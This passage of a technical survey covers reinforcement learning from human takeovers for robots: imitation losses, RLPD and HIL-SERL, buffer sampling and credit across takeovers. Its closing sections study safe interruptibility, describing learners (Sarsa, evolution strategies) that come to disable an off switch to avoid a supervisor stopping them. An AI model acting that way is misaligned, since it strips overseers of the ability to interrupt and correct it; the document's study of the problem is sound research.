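$$L_{\text{actor}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-Q(s,\pi(s))\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\big[\lVert \pi(s) - a_H \rVert^2\big].$$

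Suppose the robot has to choose how far to shift the peg sideways. The person shifted it 2 mm. The critic's highest value is at 4 mm, and the value falls by $k$ times the squared distance from there. The actor then settles at

$$\frac{4k + 2\lambda}{k + \lambda} \text{ mm}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and a nearly flat critic ($k = 0.01$), the actor shifts the peg 2.02 mm, almost exactly as far as the person did. At $k = 1$ it shifts the peg 3 mm, and at $k = 10$ about 3.8 mm. So a fixed $\lambda$ means strong imitation early in training, when the critic hardly distinguishes between actions, and weaker imitation once it does. However, a steep critic outweighs the imitation term just as easily when the critic is wrong. Multiplying all the rewards by ten also has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by ten.

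The cloning term doesn't change the critic's loss, so unlike DQfD's margin loss, it doesn't push down the values of untested actions. It helps with those actions indirectly, by keeping the actor close to the person's actions. The bootstrapped target uses the action the actor would take next, so the target then relies on actions for which there are data.

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) adds this cloning term to PVP. The critic keeps the ±1 labels and the reward-free TD loss, and the actor minimizes $-Q$ plus a cloning loss with weight 1. In MetaDrive, with a programmed expert in place of the person and eight runs per method, the combination needed less intervention than PVP alone. Peng, Liu and Zhou then trained a wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot from scratch, with about seven minutes of supervision per task. The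 delivery robot learned to drive down a corridor from camera images and avoided a walking person in 90% of trials, compared with 45% for cloning on a similar amount of human data. They did not test the robots without the cloning term, so only the simulation shows what the term adds.

### Two systems from 2025

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ConRFT*, used the same kind of actor loss to fine-tune a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Training starts offline with 20 to 30 demonstrations of a task. The critic's loss at this stage holds down the values of actions that are absent from the demonstrations, and the actor's loss is

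$$\beta L_{BC} + \eta L_Q,$$

where $L_Q$ is the $-Q$ term. Without the cloning term, the offline policy failed every trial on all eight tasks. With it, the average success rate was 39%. This fits the argument for DQfD's margin loss, which was also strongest before the agent had begun to act.

The robot then practises while a person watches and takes over when needed. The takeovers join the demonstrations in a buffer that supplies half of each batch. Chen and colleagues lower $\beta$ and raise $\eta$ at this stage, but keep some cloning because a sudden change in the policy could be unsafe when the robot is touching things. In the loss as written, the cloning term covers both buffers, so it also pulls the policy towards the robot's own past actions. The term therefore serves partly to limit how much the policy changes, as well as to imitate people.

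After 15 to 90 minutes of practice, depending on the task, ConRFT's average success rate was 96%. HG-DAgger started from an equally good policy and had the same number of practice episodes, but reached only 65%. Its success rate at hanging a decorative knot fell from 55% to 50%. The researchers blame inconsistent corrections, such as varying insertion angles. Supervised learning doesn't identify which angle works best, and a policy trained with a squared-distance loss can settle between two good ones. The reward also taught the ConRFT policy to work faster, with an average of 31 steps per episode compared with 56 for HG-DAgger.

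These results are good evidence for adding reinforcement learning to imitation, but weaker evidence that the cloning term helps reinforcement learning, because the study has no practice run without that term. The nearest comparison is HIL-SERL, which has no imitation term and reached 32% in the same time. But it trained a policy from scratch, and it usually needs more than two hours on these tasks.

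A second system uses a different kind of reinforcement learning. In Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, the robot's policy writes each movement as a string of numbers, and a separate copy of the model, called VLAC, supplies the reward by comparing two camera images and estimating how much progress the robot has made. The policy learns with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which relies on actions that a recent version of the policy chose. The human data therefore go into a separate buffer, and the only loss on them is

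$$-\sum \log \pi(a_H \mid s),$$

which penalises the policy for giving the person's actions a low probability. It is behaviour cloning for a policy that outputs probabilities.

The human data came from operators who watched the policy and then demonstrated what to do in situations where it tended to fail. These demonstrations serve the same purpose as takeovers, though they are not strictly takeovers. Reinforcement learning without human help reached a final average success rate of 88% over four tasks. Demonstrations collected beforehand raised it to 93%, and demonstrations given during training raised it to 98%. On a rice-scooping task, however, success fell from 100% to 70% with the demonstrations collected beforehand. Each figure comes from ten trials, too few to tell whether the cloning did harm.

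Zhai and colleagues say that the value of the demonstrations depended heavily on the operators' data-collection habits. They list this as a limitation because they have no fixed rule for when to step in or which examples to keep. Another laboratory could use the same loss and get different results because its operators step in at different moments.

### Correcting recorded play

A person can also correct an agent without taking control. In Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, a labeller looks at a short recorded segment of play, picks a state in which the agent chose badly, and names a better action. Unlike the log of a takeover, this recording has a reward and a next state for the agent's poor action but not for the person's, which was never carried out. The person's action therefore can't be trained on with the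 same update as the agent's experience, and the label can only enter training through an imitation term.

The method, ICoPro, trains on these labels and on a *proxy reward*, which only roughly describes what the designer wants. After collecting new play and labels, it alternates between two training phases. The first uses only the margin loss, with a small margin of 0.05, until the network's highest-valued action matches 98% of the labels. The second adds one-step and multi-step TD losses on the proxy reward, which spread the effect of the labels to other states. It keeps the margin loss so that the network still matches the labels.

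During this second phase, ICoPro also applies the margin loss to unlabelled states, using *pseudo-labels* in place of human labels. The pseudo-label for a state is the action that an older copy of the network rates highest, and this copy changes only after each pass through the data. Pseudo-labels reduce the number of labels a person has to give and keep the policy close to the one that has just learned the corrections.

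The order of the phases can matter a great deal. In the Atari game Hero, ICoPro scored about 23,300. Without the margin-only phase it scored 8,400, far below the 17,800 of an adapted DQfD that had neither that phase nor pseudo-labels. This is probably because pseudo-labels reinforce the actions the network already ranks highest, so they lower the score if the corrections haven't yet changed that ranking. In the other games, leaving out the margin-only phase reduced scores much less when labels were plentiful.

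With labels on at most 1% of the agent's steps, ICoPro usually scored close to its simulated labeller. In Boxing, the labeller scored 66 and ICoPro 62, compared with 42 for the adapted DQfD, 25 for a version of HG-DAgger and 2 for learning from rewards alone. With the larger of two label budgets, an adapted PVP did worse than the adapted DQfD in all seven of the harder games, with or without rewards. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to PVP's labels of ±1, which can't adjust to the size of each game's returns. This supports the view that scale explains PVP's trouble with rewards in MetaDrive. However, PVP was designed for continuous takeovers, and this test gave it occasional labels on recordings instead.

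They also replaced some of the labels with random actions. Replacing up to about 25% made little difference, and with 50% replaced the agent did better than the labeller. This is encouraging, but the simulated labeller had an advantage that people lack, because it used its own value estimates to pick the states where the agent had lost the most. In a small test with real people, 500 labels gave a score of 7.8 in Pong, while cloning those labels alone gave −11.3.

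### The assumption about the person

All these imitation terms favour the person's action before there is any evidence that it worked. Peng and colleagues admit this most plainly, listing as a limitation the assumption that people always demonstrate the desired action and warning that poor human behaviour will damage learning. In the follow-up on mobile robots, Peng, Liu and Zhou write that "we can assume human actions to be optimal" and derive the cloning term from that. Yet the programmed expert in their simulation reached its destination in only about 80% of episodes.

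ConRFT and ICoPro assume less about the quality of corrections, because both keep a task reward that can outweigh a poor one. Jiang and colleagues say that their labeller need not be optimal. But within each method's imitation loss, a careless correction has the same weight as a careful one. Jiang and colleagues suggest changing the balance between imitation and reinforcement learning if one source is less reliable, but the new balance would still apply equally to all states and corrections.

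Some of the newest robot systems rate the agent's actions by their results but exempt the person's. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) introduced RECAP, a training recipe in which a value function estimates whether each recorded action did better or worse than expected. A VLA learns to reproduce all the actions, with this estimate as an extra input. When the robot works alone, the input is always set to "better". On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed per hour and roughly halved its failure rate.

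*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops, marks every human correction as good, regardless of the value function's estimate. The RECAP baseline in *ROVE* does the same for its later human segments. If the person in the peg example first moved the peg the wrong way, such a system would label that movement "better" along with the rest of the takeover.

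## Giving every transition the same update

A learner avoids favoring the person's mistakes if its updates never treat the person's actions as correct by default. With $\lambda$ set to zero, the person's actions go into the replay buffer as ordinary experience, and the critic estimates each action's value from the reward and state that followed.

### Why it doesn't matter who acted

The one-step target, $r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$, doesn't depend on who chose the recorded action, because the reward and next state follow from the action, and $a'$ comes from the learner's current policy. If the robot had lifted the peg off the rim by chance, that lift would have had the same target as the person's.

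The target also separates a good action from a bad one that follows it. Suppose the person lifts the peg at step 80 and then shifts it away from the hole. The critic's value for the state after the lift is 0.60 if the policy acts from there, so the lift's target is 0.594. The shift leads to a state worth 0.30, so its target is 0.297. With a ten-step target like DQfD's, the lift's target would also depend on the shift, because it would include the person's next nine actions.

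If the critic is a table with one entry per state and action, Q-learning reaches the right values no matter who chose the actions, as long as the data keep covering every entry. A robot that sees camera images and moves continuously can't cover every state and action. In practice, its data have to include the movements that lead to success, which takeovers can supply, and the bad actions that the critic overrates, which the agent tries on its own. Training also has to stay stable, because the network learns from its own estimates and an error in one state's value can enter another state's target and grow.

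The reward has to be right during takeovers too. In HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues compute it with an image classifier, typically trained on 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. If the classifier mistakes a peg held at the mouth of the hole for an inserted one, the critic learns that holding it there is the goal. Their classifiers were generally over 95% accurate, and the team collected extra examples where errors remained.

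The state should also contain whatever the person is reacting to. Suppose the person can see that the peg is tilted, but the robot's cameras don't show it. Pushing down may then work for the person and fail for the robot, even though the log records the same state in both cases.

None of these conditions requires a skilled person. But when the only reward comes at the end of a task, such as putting a peg in a hole, and the untrained agent never gets there, the same-update treatment needs a person who sometimes succeeds. A cloning term requires more than occasional success, because the person's usual action has to be worth copying.

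### RLPD

Most of the robot systems that use this treatment build on *RLPD* (reinforcement learning with prior data). In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) asked whether a standard off-policy learner could use recorded data without pre-training or an imitation term. They started from *soft actor–critic* (SAC), which gives the actor a bonus for acting randomly so that it keeps exploring. Simply giving SAC the recordings worked poorly on hard tasks. RLPD keeps SAC's basic losses but changes how the data are sampled and how the critics are built and trained.

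It trains ten critics. For each update it usually picks two at random and puts the lower of their estimates in the target. Leaving out the randomness bonus, which is optional here, the target and the critics' loss are

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i \in Z} Q_{\theta'_i}(s', a'), \qquad L_Q = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_{\theta_i}(s,a) - y)^2\big],$$

where $Z$ is the random pair and $\theta'_i$ is a slowly updated copy of critic $i$. The actor's loss is

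$$L_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} Q_{\theta_i}(s,\tilde a) + \alpha \log \pi(\tilde a \mid s)\Big], \qquad \tilde a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the randomness bonus. This loss takes states from the buffer but replaces the recorded actions with the actor's own, $\tilde a$. A person's action can therefore influence the actor only through the critics.

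Each batch of 256 transitions is half recorded data and half the agent's own experience. On tasks without camera images, RLPD makes 20 updates for every step the agent takes. It needs many updates because the recordings help only through bootstrapping, which carries a reward back one step at a time. In the peg episode, the reward has to pass through 69 targets to reach the first lift.

The slow copies add a further delay, since each update moves them only 0.5% of the way towards the current critics. They take about 200 updates to close nearly two-thirds of the gap. That is 200 steps of practice at one update per step, but only ten steps at 20 updates per step.

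So many updates on so little data can make a critic fit the noise in its targets. Training an ensemble of ten critics reduces this overfitting. Ball and colleagues also tried penalising large weights and randomly switching off parts of the network, but the ensemble worked best overall.

The remaining change is *layer normalisation*, which rescales the outputs of a hidden layer so that, taken together as a vector, they have the same length for every input. If $\psi(s,a)$ is this vector and $w$ holds the weights of the final layer, then

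$$|Q(s,a)| = |w^\top \mathrm{relu}(\psi(s,a))| \le \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert \psi(s,a) \rVert \le \lVert w \rVert,$$

taking the fixed length as 1. (The relu function sets negative numbers to zero.) However far an action lies from the recorded ones, its value can't exceed this bound. In a toy test, Ball and colleagues trained small networks on points from a limited region. Outside that region, the ordinary network's output kept growing, while the normalised network's output stayed bounded.

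### Why the margin loss became unnecessary

DQfD needed its margin loss because the network gave arbitrary values to untried actions, such as pressing "fire", and bootstrapping spread those values to other states. Layer normalisation bounds these values, but it doesn't correct a moderate error, such as valuing "fire" at 0.7 when "up" is worth 0.3, because both numbers are well within the bound.

In RLPD, the agent acts from the start and corrects that error through its own experience. Half of every batch comes from that experience, so each failure soon lowers the estimate. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates may also help, since separately initialised critics tend to disagree most where they have no data. But it can't be essential, because RLPD did better with a single critic in the target on a large maze task and a humanoid walking task.

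Unlike the margin loss, RLPD lets an untested action have a high estimated value, within limits, so the agent tries it and may find that it works better than what the person did.

Ball and colleagues' ablations support this explanation. They trained a simulated hand to spin a pen, open a door and move a ball, using only the 22 human demonstrations from a set of 500 recordings. RLPD still beat the best earlier method, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any task. Training only on recorded data wasn't enough either, which fits the idea that the agent's own trials correct the remaining errors. Layer normalisation made less difference with the broader data from all 500 recordings, where it slightly lowered the average score on the ball task.

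The best evidence that the recordings don't have to be good comes from six maze tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk to a goal. The recordings contained only inefficient routes, but a learner could join parts of them into better ones. RLPD effectively solved all six mazes with less than a third of the practice that earlier methods had.

Ball and colleagues overstate slightly when they call their method, RLPD, "agnostic to the quality of the data". The maze recordings were poor as complete routes but contained useful pieces. Hosu and Rebedea's agent for Montezuma's Revenge also drew half of each batch from human play, and it scored barely more than random button-pressing. Splitting batches evenly isn't enough without a stable critic and data from which the reward can spread. RLPD's experiments include no takeovers, because all the prior data existed before training began.

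### From RLPD to HIL-SERL

*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied RLPD to real robot arms. The system learned to insert circuit boards, route cables and move objects between bins in 25 to 50 minutes per policy, using demonstrations but no takeovers. HIL-SERL adds human takeovers to this approach.

Training begins with 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a *demonstration buffer*. Once the robot starts to practise, the system stores every takeover transition in both this buffer and the *online buffer*. The agent's own transitions go only into the online buffer. A separate process draws half of each batch from each buffer, applies RLPD's losses and periodically sends new weights to the robot.

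Opening or closing a gripper is a choice from a short list, so HIL-SERL uses a separate critic for it. It trains this critic with the same double Q-learning loss as DQfD but leaves out the margin loss, even though that loss would be easy to compute for so few actions.

Luo and colleagues found that the robot learned faster when people made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. They advise against repeatedly completing the task for the robot in long takeovers, because this inflates early value estimates.

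### Sampling as a hidden weight

Although the losses ignore who acted, the two buffers don't. Suppose the online buffer holds 20,000 transitions and the demonstration buffer 5,000. Each half of a batch comes from one buffer, so the chance that a given draw picks a particular agent transition is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{20{,}000} = 0.0025\%.$$

A takeover transition is in both buffers, so its chance is

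$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{20{,}000} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{5{,}000} = 0.0125\%,$$

which is five times as high. A transition from one of the initial demonstrations is only in the smaller buffer, so it is four times as likely to come up as an agent transition.

In general, a takeover transition has a relative weight of $1 + N_{\text{online}}/N_{\text{demo}}$, where the two $N$s are the buffer sizes. This weight grows after people stop intervening. In the example, it rises from 5 to 11 if the agent collects 30,000 more transitions by itself. HIL-SERL used 32,000 online transitions and 20 demonstrations of at most 100 steps each to learn to insert a memory card. If people controlled a tenth of the online steps, each takeover transition had a final weight of at least 7.

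A larger $\lambda$ pulls the policy harder towards the person's action, whatever its result, whereas sampling a transition more often makes the critic fit that transition's target more closely. If the person shifted the peg the wrong way, frequent sampling helps the critic learn that the shift was a poor choice.

However, oversampling can distort values when the state leaves out something that matters. Suppose the person made the final push into the hole four times and succeeded every time, because the person could see that the peg was straight, while the robot succeeded on only four of its 20 attempts. With each attempt counted once, the push's estimated success rate is 33%. Counting each of the person's attempts five times raises the estimate to 60%, three times the robot's own rate of 20%.

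Luo and colleagues credit much of HIL-SERL's success to off-policy learning, which they describe as dynamically weighting human data by its relevance to the current policy. Neither the critic's loss nor the actor's includes such a weight. Every transition in a batch counts equally in the critic's loss, and the buffer sizes determine how often each transition is sampled. The description makes more sense for the actor, which can move away from the person's actions once the critic assigns higher values to other actions.

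Takeover data can also affect the policy more strongly each time they are sampled. In *E2HiL*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained HIL-SERL to touch a cube and estimated how much each sample changed the randomness of the policy. The average effect was 10.3 for takeover samples and 0.2 for the agent's own. The estimate takes the recorded state but draws actions from the policy, which suggests that the difference comes mainly from the states where people step in. In those states, the critic's values for the available actions differ widely.

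Some of this influence seems harmful. Deng and colleagues left the samples with the largest and smallest effects out of the actor's updates, and most of those samples came from takeovers. Average success over six real tasks rose from 67% to 84%. On a block-insertion task, removing the same share of samples at random did not help as much.

### What HIL-SERL achieved

Luo and colleagues trained 12 skills on one or two robot arms and tested each policy 100 times. HIL-SERL succeeded in every trial. They compared it with imitation learning, but the imitation method varied by skill.

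| Skill | Training (hours) | Imitation method | Imitation success | Cycle time, imitation (s) | Cycle time, HIL-SERL (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card insertion | 1.5 | HG-DAgger | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Solid-state drive assembly | 1 | HG-DAgger | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| USB grasp and insertion | 2.5 | HG-DAgger | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Cable clipping | 1.25 | HG-DAgger | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 | HG-DAgger | 77% | 6.5 | 2.7 |
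| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 | HG-DAgger | 79% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 | HG-DAgger | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Car dashboard assembly | 2 | HG-DAgger | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Object handover | 2.5 | HG-DAgger | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Timing belt assembly | 6 | HG-DAgger | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whipping out a Jenga block | 1.25 | Cloning, 50 demonstrations | 8% | – | – |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | Cloning, 200 demonstrations | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

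The imitation policies averaged 49.7% success and 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 100% and 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL. On the ten skills where the imitation baseline was HG-DAgger, its average success rate was 54.2%. Neither average includes the test of the whole shelf assembly, in which HIL-SERL succeeded in all ten attempts and HG-DAgger in one. Even 100 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

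HG-DAgger had the same number of episodes as HIL-SERL and a comparable number of takeovers, so the ten-skill comparison is fairly even on human effort. Jenga and object flipping provide little evidence about takeovers, because it is impractical for a person to intervene in such fast movements. For Jenga, HIL-SERL used 30 demonstrations and no corrections.

The discount factor explains much of the gain in speed. It was 0.97 for the memory card task, and the robot acted ten times a second. At the start, a success after 8.3 seconds is therefore worth about $0.97^{83} = 0.08$, while one after 4.8 seconds is worth about 0.23. This strongly rewards the actor for working faster than the person, whereas HG-DAgger does not reward speed.

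Luo and colleagues also compared HIL-SERL with other methods on three of the skills.

| Method | Human data | Use of imitation | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 20 demonstrations, plus takeovers where practical | none | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL without takeovers | 200 demonstrations | none | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL without human data | none | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
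| DAPG | 200 demonstrations | pulls actions towards demonstrations | 8% | 18% | 72% |
| IBRL | 200 demonstrations | combines a cloned policy with a learned one | 75% | 0% | 95% |
| Residual RL | 200 demonstrations | learns corrections to a cloned policy | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| HG-DAgger | same episodes, comparable takeovers | imitation only | 29% | 41% | 46% (plain cloning) |
| Diffusion Policy | 200 demonstrations | imitation only | 27% | 18% | 56% |
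| Behaviour cloning | 200 demonstrations | imitation only | 12% | 35% | 46% |

The first two rows show the value of takeovers most clearly. Ten times as many demonstrations couldn't replace corrections on the two assembly tasks. The algorithm was the same, so the difference must come from the human data. Takeovers supply data from the states where the robot gets stuck.

The table is weaker evidence on whether an imitation term helps. DAPG and HIL-SERL without takeovers both had 200 demonstrations, but only DAPG pulled its actions towards them. DAPG did worse on the memory card and flipping but better on the dashboard, with 18% against 0%. Other differences between the algorithms may have contributed. Luo and colleagues didn't run the most useful comparison, which would be to add a cloning term to HIL-SERL and train it with the same kind of takeovers.

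They did examine what the critic had learned about inserting the memory card. In each recorded state, they added small random changes to the action and measured how much the critic's value varied. As training went on, the states that the robot visited most gained higher values, and those values varied more with the action. The critic's values had come to reflect that a small change in movement could ruin an insertion. DQfD's margin loss imposes a gap between the values of different actions from the start, but here the gap came from the results of the robot's and the operator's attempts.

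### Systems that keep the recipe

Several recent systems use almost the same procedure. *USER* (Zang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software for training on several robots at once. Its version of RLPD has ten critics and draws half of each batch from a demonstration buffer. Takeovers go into that buffer and the robot's autonomous attempts go into the online buffer, so a takeover transition is as likely to be sampled as one from an initial demonstration. Policies for inserting a peg and plugging in a charger reached near-perfect success within about 2,000 seconds. Zang and colleagues used HG-DAgger instead for a pretrained vision-language-action model with about three billion parameters.

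*CIDER* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) stores corrections as "additional off-policy experience" and applies the RLPD update. Policies trained separately on six household and industrial tasks each succeeded in all 20 trials. A single policy was then trained on the six tasks one after another. To stop it forgetting, *CIDER* adds a loss that makes the policy imitate its own earlier version, not the person, on states from previous tasks.

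*SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) makes the coverage condition easier to meet. Its robot inserts industrial connectors with 0.2 to 0.4 mm of clearance. Scripted movements handle the approach. During the insertion itself, the learned policy controls only three directions of motion, and the operator can make corrections only in those three. The robot learned the task reliably within three hours and became faster than the skilled person who had demonstrated it.

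### What the update leaves unused

These losses don't use the person's judgement that lifting the peg was a good idea, or the press that the person overrode. This matters most early in training, while the critics still value every movement near the rim at about zero. The robot may press against the rim again in the next episode, and the person then has to repeat the correction. Full demonstrations shorten this phase by putting successful endings in the buffer from the start, but people may still have to control the robot much of the time. When Deng and colleagues ran HIL-SERL on six tasks, their operators controlled an average of 59% of the robot's steps.

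## How value passes across the moment of takeover

The robot's last action before a takeover leads to a state in which the person acts next. If the person then succeeds, some of the credit can go to the action that made the takeover necessary. The amount depends on the target in the value loss, and several methods change it deliberately by attaching a reward or penalty to the takeover itself.

### One bad action and four good ones

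In a shortened peg episode with a discount factor of 0.9, the robot tilts the peg against the rim and earns no reward. The person then takes over and lifts, shifts, straightens and inserts the peg in four steps, the last of which earns a reward of 1. A small sideways movement would have been better than tilting. It would have let the robot insert the peg on the next step, so it is worth 0.9.

A ten-step return, like the one in DQfD, adds up the recorded rewards regardless of who earned them. The episode ends within ten steps, so there is nothing to bootstrap from, and the tilt's target is

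$$0 + 0.9 \cdot 0 + 0.9^2 \cdot 0 + 0.9^3 \cdot 0 + 0.9^4 \cdot 1 = 0.656.$$

One-step Q-learning reaches the same figure more slowly. At first the tilt's target is 0, because the state after it has no value yet. Replay then raises the value of the person's fourth step to 1, the third to 0.9, the second to 0.81 and the first to 0.729. The tilt's target becomes $0.9 \times 0.729 = 0.656$ only once the first step has its value.

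The ten-step return measures what the robot and the person earned together. Q-learning takes the highest-valued next action, whoever performed it, so its 0.656 is what the robot could earn by tilting the peg and then recovering as the person did. If the person had needed eight steps, the ten-step return would be 0.43, but Q-learning could still reach 0.656 once the robot found a four-step recovery in its own practice. Neither figure measures what the robot would earn today, which is nothing if it would keep pressing against the rim after tilting the peg.

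Both figures still put the tilt below the sideways movement, because recovering takes time and discounting shrinks later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, though, the gap would be small, with 0.96 for the tilt and 0.99 for the sideways movement.

An actor–critic target is meant to measure what the current policy would earn. In HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues take the next action from that policy, so the tilt's target is

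$$y = 0 + 0.9\, Q(s_1, \pi(s_1)),$$

where $s_1$ is the state in which the person took over. Suppose the policy still proposes pressing down there. The person overrode that press, so the log doesn't contain its outcome, and the critic can only estimate its value from similar states and actions.

| Critic's value for the untried press | Tilt's target | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | correct for the current policy |
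| 0.729, the same as the person's lift | 0.656 | credits the robot with a recovery it can't yet make |
| 1.05 | 0.945 | ranks the tilt above the better movement |

The person's steps have the same problem. The lift's target depends on what the policy would do in the next state, where the person again acted instead. Only the last human step's target comes entirely from the log, because the episode ends there. If the policy learns to recover, its proposals will resemble the person's actions and the tilt's target will approach 0.656, which by then is correct. An imitation term on the actor speeds this up.

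### Why long takeovers inflate values

This explains much of HIL-SERL's advice against long takeovers that end in success. If the person steps in at $s_1$ every time and always finishes the task, every recorded path from $s_1$ ends with a reward, and the buffer has no example of the robot failing from there. A network trained only on successes near the rim is likely to give the robot's untried press a high value too, and that value passes back to the tilt.

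If the person lifts the peg and lets go after one step, the robot has to act in the next state. It may fail, which would give the critic a real outcome for one of the robot's own actions. The four-step takeover leaves four of the robot's proposed actions untested, compared with one in the short takeover.

The problem is worst early in training, when the policy's proposals differ most from the person's actions and the robot has few experiences of its own to correct the critic. HIL-SERL makes the problem worse by oversampling takeovers.

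Multi-step returns inflate the tilt's value more directly, because they can do so even when the critic's estimates are accurate. A learner can prevent this by summing rewards only up to the handover and bootstrapping from there. For the last action before a takeover, this gives the one-step target again, which still uses the critic's estimate for the same untried proposal.

### Learning as if no one had interrupted

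Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), asked when an agent can learn its task as if no one would ever interrupt it. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. These shutdowns reduce the average payoff of going out to about 0.5. A robot that counts them as part of the task will learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted the boxes brought in.

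They therefore model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, which mixes agent and human actions, as any training with takeovers does. An agent is *safely interruptible* if the policy it follows when left alone still converges to the best policy for the uninterrupted task.

Q-learning has this property. Its target uses the value of the best next action, whether or not a person then prevents that action. Orseau and Armstrong prove the result for a table of values, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A person who always steps in at the same place breaks this condition, so the proof lets the chance of an interruption approach 1, but not too quickly. One schedule that works is $1 - c'/\log t$ at step $t$, with the rate of random exploration falling as $c/\log t$, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants between 0 and 1. The long takeovers in the peg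 example also break this condition, because the robot never gets to try its own action.

Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, doesn't have the property. Its target uses the next action that was actually executed:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{executed}}).$$

Sarsa learns the value of acting with interruptions included. To show the harm, Orseau and Armstrong construct a task with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. The agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.9 per step, which is worth 1.8 in total, or move to a second state for a reward of 1 per step, which is worth 2. In the second state, a person may force it to take an action that gives no reward. If this happens at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay and never enters the second state.

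A helpful takeover instead biases Sarsa's values upward. In the peg example, the action executed after the tilt is the person's lift, so the tilt keeps its value of 0.656 as long as the person keeps taking over, even if the robot never learns to recover.

*Safe-Sarsa* makes a small repair by drawing the next action in the target as a fresh sample from the agent's own policy, whether or not the agent got to execute it. HIL-SERL's critic uses the same kind of target, so it has the right form to ignore takeovers. However, the proof covers only tabular values, not a neural network that has to estimate the value of untried actions.

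Q-learning and Sarsa differ in whether the next action in the target comes from the agent's policy or from the log. People often explain the difference as off-policy versus on-policy learning, but *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this is not quite right, because Safe-Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interruptions.

They tested this in small grid worlds, including one where a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. Q-learning and the Safe-Sarsa-style update left the switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa disabled it. Evolution strategies, which adjust a policy using only the total reward of whole episodes, also disabled it. The result for evolution strategies is relevant to any learner that relies on whole-episode returns, because those returns include the effects of every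 takeover.

Ignoring changes to its actions can also make an agent perform worse. In another grid world, the agent can earn a small reward by drinking whisky, but many of its moves are then random and tend to lead away from the goal. The agents that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, because their updates ignored the random moves just as they ignored the supervisor's stops. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can train an agent to avoid the whisky and leave the off switch alone by recording the random moves as part of how the environment responds and the supervisor's stops as changes to the action. For a robot arm, the equivalent is to log a worn motor's errors as part of the environment and a person's takeover as a change in who controls the arm.

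Safe interruptibility requires the final policy to be the one the agent would have learned without the person, whereas an imitation loss trains the agent to copy the person's actions. If the warehouse robot cloned its shutdowns, it would learn to switch itself off in the rain. Copying makes sense if the person is demonstrating the task, but much less sense if they took control for another reason, such as to keep the robot dry or to borrow it for another job, and the log usually doesn't record the reason.

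### Penalising the start of a takeover

People usually take over because something has gone wrong, so a takeover is evidence about the agent's behaviour. A year before HIL-SERL, some of the same researchers built *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which takes its reward only from takeovers. It gives −1 to the step just before a person steps in and 0 to every other step, then runs RLPD on all the data, including the person's steps.

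In the peg example, the tilt gets −1. The sideways movement gets 0, because the robot then finishes alone. The person's four steps also get 0, so the method never treats them as correct. Its central assumption is that people can recognise a mistake more easily than fix it. For example, a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision has identified a problem, but hard braking is a poor behaviour to imitate.

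The theory separates the person's skill from the person's judgement. Let $V^*$ be the return of the best policy, $V^{\text{exp}}$ the return of the person's own actions, and $V^{\text{ref}}$ the return of a reference policy that represents the standard by which the person judges the agent. The person usually steps in when the agent's action falls short of that standard by more than $\delta$. Luo and colleagues show that the shortfall of the learned policy is at most

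$$\min\{V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how often the learned policy disagrees with the person or the reference. Their corresponding bound for DAgger has only $V^* - V^{\text{exp}}$ in place of the minimum. If the best possible return is 1, a person who scores 0.4 but judges by the standard of a policy that scores 0.9 contributes 0.1 to RLIF's bound and 0.6 to DAgger's.

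This improvement is smaller than it looks because the proof also assumes that the person's own actions would never trigger a takeover. If the person judges by the reference policy's standard, those actions can't be far below it, so $V^{\text{exp}}$ can be lower than $V^{\text{ref}}$ by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. In the example, $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ would have to be at least 0.5, which makes the last term of the bound large unless $\epsilon$ is small. The result also compares two upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that RLIF will do better on any particular task.

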